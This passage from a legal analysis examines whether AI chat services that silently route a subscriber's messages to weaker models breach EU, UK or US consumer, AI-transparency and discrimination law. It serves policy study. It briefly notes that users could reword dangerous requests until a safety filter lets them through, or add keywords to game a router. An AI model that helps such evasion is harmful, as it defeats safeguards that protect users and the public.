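The customer then has at least 30 days to cancel without charge, unless the company lets her keep the unchanged service at no extra cost, for example through a setting that turns routing off. When ChatGPT began overriding subscribers' choices for emotional messages in September 2025, a European subscriber could have argued that OpenAI owed them advance notice. OpenAI could have replied that occasional switches have only a minor effect, or that these conditions did not apply because the safeguard was necessary to keep the service up to standard.

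The rule on changes fits less well if the router was already running when Rahima signed up, because the provider hasn't changed the service. She would argue instead that the service never matched the menu. She could ask the provider to correct the problem and claim a price reduction if it didn't. Suppose she sends 300 messages in a month, the weaker model answers 40 of them, and a court values those answers at half the proper amount. The reduction would be €20 × 40/300 × 0.5 = €1.33. Few people would sue for that, but since June 2023 EU countries have had to let qualified organizations, such as consumer associations, bring collective claims.

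### What the AI Act makes companies disclose

The EU AI Act doesn't require a service to name the model that answered. Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 has required companies that offer chatbots to make sure people know they are dealing with an AI system, unless that is obvious. Separate rules cover marking AI-generated content and disclosing deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. Rahima already knows she is using an AI, so the chatbot rule doesn't give her any new information.

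The same article requires organizations that use emotion recognition systems to tell the people exposed to them. This rule doesn't cover a classifier that routes distressed messages to another model based only on their words, because the Act defines emotion recognition as working from biometric data, such as a face or a voice. The Act's much stricter duties for high-risk systems apply to uses such as hiring and credit scoring and don't generally cover a chat service. EU legislators agreed to postpone the main start date for those duties from August 2026 to December 2027.

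California comes closer to requiring services to name the model. Its AI Transparency Act requires large providers to embed hidden data, including the system's name and version number, in the images, video and audio that their systems generate. A 2025 amendment postponed the Act to August 2, 2026. The law doesn't cover text, and "system" could mean the product rather than the model behind it. Since 2022, EU consumer law has required online sellers to tell customers when they used automated decision-making to personalize a price, but no equivalent rule covers personalized quality.

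### Can language stand for ethnicity?

Consumer law protects Rahima because the service broke its promise. Discrimination law could protect her even if the terms allowed the switching. The router applies the same length rule to everyone, so the relevant concept is indirect discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate impact. It occurs when a neutral rule burdens a protected group more than others without adequate justification, even if nobody intended that result.

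The EU's Race Equality Directive of 2000 bans indirect discrimination by racial or ethnic origin in services available to the public, and national laws that implement it remain in force. Language isn't a protected characteristic in the directive, so Rahima must connect her way of writing to her ethnic origin. In CHEZ (2015), a Bulgarian case, the EU's Court of Justice listed language, nationality, religion and cultural background among the things that help define an ethnic group.

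Two years later, in Jyske Finans, the same court made such claims harder to win. A Danish lender asked customers born outside the EU and a few neighboring countries for extra identity documents. The court held that country of birth does not by itself establish ethnic origin, and that a rule is indirectly discriminatory only if it disadvantages a particular ethnic group. If Rahima complained on behalf of all second-language writers, she would probably lose, because that group includes Germans and Brazilians. Her claim would be stronger if she showed that the router downgrades Bengali customers more often than others who send equivalent requests. Speakers of a dialect such as African American English would have a stronger claim, at least where the law recognizes indirect discrimination, because the dialect is more closely tied to one ethnic group.

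The UK's Equality Act 2010 bans indirect discrimination by service providers in England, Wales and Scotland. Race under the Act includes ethnic and national origins. The Act also treats a company as refusing a service if it doesn't provide the quality it usually provides to the public, or to the section of the public that includes the customer. This wording suits a router well because Rahima can still use the service but gets a worse version of it.

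She wouldn't have to explain how the router produces the gap. In Essop v Home Office (2017), black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test much less often than white colleagues, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court ruled that they didn't have to show why the test caused the disadvantage, only that it did. This removes a serious obstacle for customers who have only paired audit results and can't inspect the router.

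They still need to show a disadvantage. Koul's length-based router downgraded many Indian English questions, but with almost no measured loss of accuracy. A provider could argue that switching users to a model with equally good answers harms nobody. Rahima could say that losing the model she paid for is itself a disadvantage, and in CHEZ the court held that the disadvantage need not be serious. Graded answers showing worse quality would make her case much stronger.

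In Meister (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whom the employer had hired, but that a refusal to give any information could help establish a presumption of discrimination, which the employer must then disprove. If this reasoning also applies to services, a company that refused to release any routing statistics would take a legal risk.

### Would cost or safety justify the rule?

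Once a customer shows a disadvantage, the company must show that the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means. Saving money alone is a weak justification. In Heskett (2020), a dispute over public sector pay, the Court of Appeal in England held that an employer can't justify discrimination solely by the wish to avoid costs, though it accepted that an employer may need to live within its means. An AI provider could argue that it has too little computing capacity to give everyone the strongest model, but it would then have to explain why it distributes that capacity by question length, which predicts difficulty badly and would cost little to replace.

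Safety is a much better reason for switching models, but a court would still examine the method. In CHEZ, the electricity company feared tampering in a mostly Roma district, so it mounted electricity meters there on poles, six to seven meters up, compared with 1.7 meters elsewhere. The court accepted preventing fraud and protecting the network as legitimate aims, but told the Bulgarian court to check whether less burdensome measures would work and whether the harm to residents outweighed the benefits.

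A filter that flags harmless biology questions more often when they come from Bengali users would face the same test. The company could easily justify having a filter, and could probably justify many false alarms. It would be harder to justify the extra false alarms for Bengali users if better training data would remove them, as retraining did for dialects in tests by Kim and colleagues.

The difference between routing harm and model bias also matters legally. If the stronger model would have answered Rahima better, the company had an alternative and must explain why it didn't use it. If every available model understands her English less well than other users' English, she could still challenge the service as a whole, but the company could argue that nobody yet knows how to build a model without that gap.

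### The narrower US position

Federal law gives Rahima little protection against a neutral rule. Title II of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 covers places such as hotels, restaurants and theaters, and a federal court refused in 2003 to extend it to AOL's chat rooms. Another statute, Section 1981, guarantees the right to make contracts regardless of race, but it prohibits only intentional discrimination. Title VI of the 1964 act covers programs that receive federal money, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that private individuals can't sue under it over disparate impact.

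The federal government has also withdrawn from enforcement. An April 2025 executive order set a policy of eliminating disparate-impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible" and directed agencies to give such cases low priority. In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its Title VI regulations. The order can't repeal statutes, so private suits over jobs and housing remain possible. Those statutes wouldn't cover a chat subscription, however. US courts have also usually declined to treat language alone as national origin, although four Supreme Court justices said in Hernandez v. New York (1991) that it might sometimes be a surrogate for race.

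In 2023 the FTC used its power over unfair practices to accuse the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition that produced more false matches in mostly Black and Asian neighborhoods. A future FTC could use the case as a model, but an agency that follows the 2025 order is unlikely to bring a similar one over routing.

California's Unruh Act explicitly protects people from discrimination by "primary language," and the state's Supreme Court has applied the act to online businesses. It generally requires intentional discrimination, so a length rule like the one that affected Rahima probably wouldn't violate it, but an instruction to send every message from native Bangla speakers to the weaker model might. A company should therefore be careful with remedies that use language explicitly. For example, equal escalation quotas in a mostly English service could reduce other languages' access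 to the stronger model, and the company would have chosen that rule knowing each user's language. The act doesn't require a company to offer services in languages other than English.

### When three companies share the work

Suppose one company builds the models, a second sells the router and a third sells Rahima the subscription. If the service fails, EU consumer law lets her seek a remedy from the third company, which made the contract with her, even if a supplier caused the failure. The Digital Content Directive gives that company a right to recover its losses, under national rules, from whichever business in the chain was responsible.

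The product company is also the obvious defendant under the Equality Act, because it provides the service to the public. Ignorance of how the router works is no defense to indirect discrimination, although a court must consider other remedies before it awards damages if the discrimination was unintended. The router company could be liable if it knowingly helped the product company to discriminate. That knowledge would be hard to prove if the router company sold a general tool and never saw evidence of a gap between groups.

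In the US, the FTC could act against each company for its own claims. It has also sometimes pursued suppliers of tools that help others deceive. It did this in 2024 with Rytr, whose AI writing service could generate fake customer reviews, but it set aside its order against the company in December 2025. The FTC would now probably be reluctant to hold a router maker responsible for what a customer put in its menu.

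Since August 2025, the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give companies that build on them information about what the models can and can't do. A router that only selects among models is generally not such a model, so the router company has no similar duty to report which requests it downgrades. The product company should write that duty into its contract and require access to the logs, because otherwise it will have to defend decisions that only the router company can explain.

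An EU directive on product liability applies to products placed on the market from December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product and lets injured people claim compensation from makers of defective components as well as from the manufacturer. It covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, so Rahima could not use it for a disappointing answer, but it might matter if a weaker model gave her dangerous medical advice. In 2025 the European Commission withdrew a separate proposed directive that would have made it easier to prove fault by AI companies.

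### Should the service have to tell her?

Providers' strongest argument against disclosure is that anyone who sees exactly when a safety filter switches models can reword a dangerous request until it gets through. Anthropic first hid its limits on AI development work for this reason. But the company can tell a user that another model answered without explaining which words triggered the switch, and it can slow down or suspend accounts that probe the filter repeatedly. Anthropic accepted the need for sturdier classifiers when it made those limits visible.

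This argument doesn't apply to a router that only saves money. The risk there is that users will learn tricks, such as adding coding keywords, to get the stronger model. Most users have no reason to do this if they can select a model and the service honors their choice.

Companies can also claim that routing is a trade secret. This claim is somewhat persuasive for the thresholds and training data, and even for model names in bulk, since a competitor could collect thousands of labeled answers and train a copy of the router. But telling a user which model wrote one answer reveals almost nothing about the router, and the Claude apps already label answers with the model's name after a switch.

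In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of a woman in Austria whom a phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data. If the company invoked trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which would weigh her rights against the company's interest in secrecy. The right to an explanation covers automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it probably doesn't apply to rerouting one chat message. A regulator could still use other powers to examine a router's thresholds in confidence.

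Choosing a model automatically makes sense for people who don't want to choose. Futurism's *Rumor Mill* quotes Perplexity's chief executive, Aravind Srinivas, as defending an automatic mode on the grounds that "the user shouldn't have to learn so much to use a product." But Rahima did choose a model, and a short label on the answer would show her that the service had overridden her choice. A button would let her rerun the request on the model she selected.
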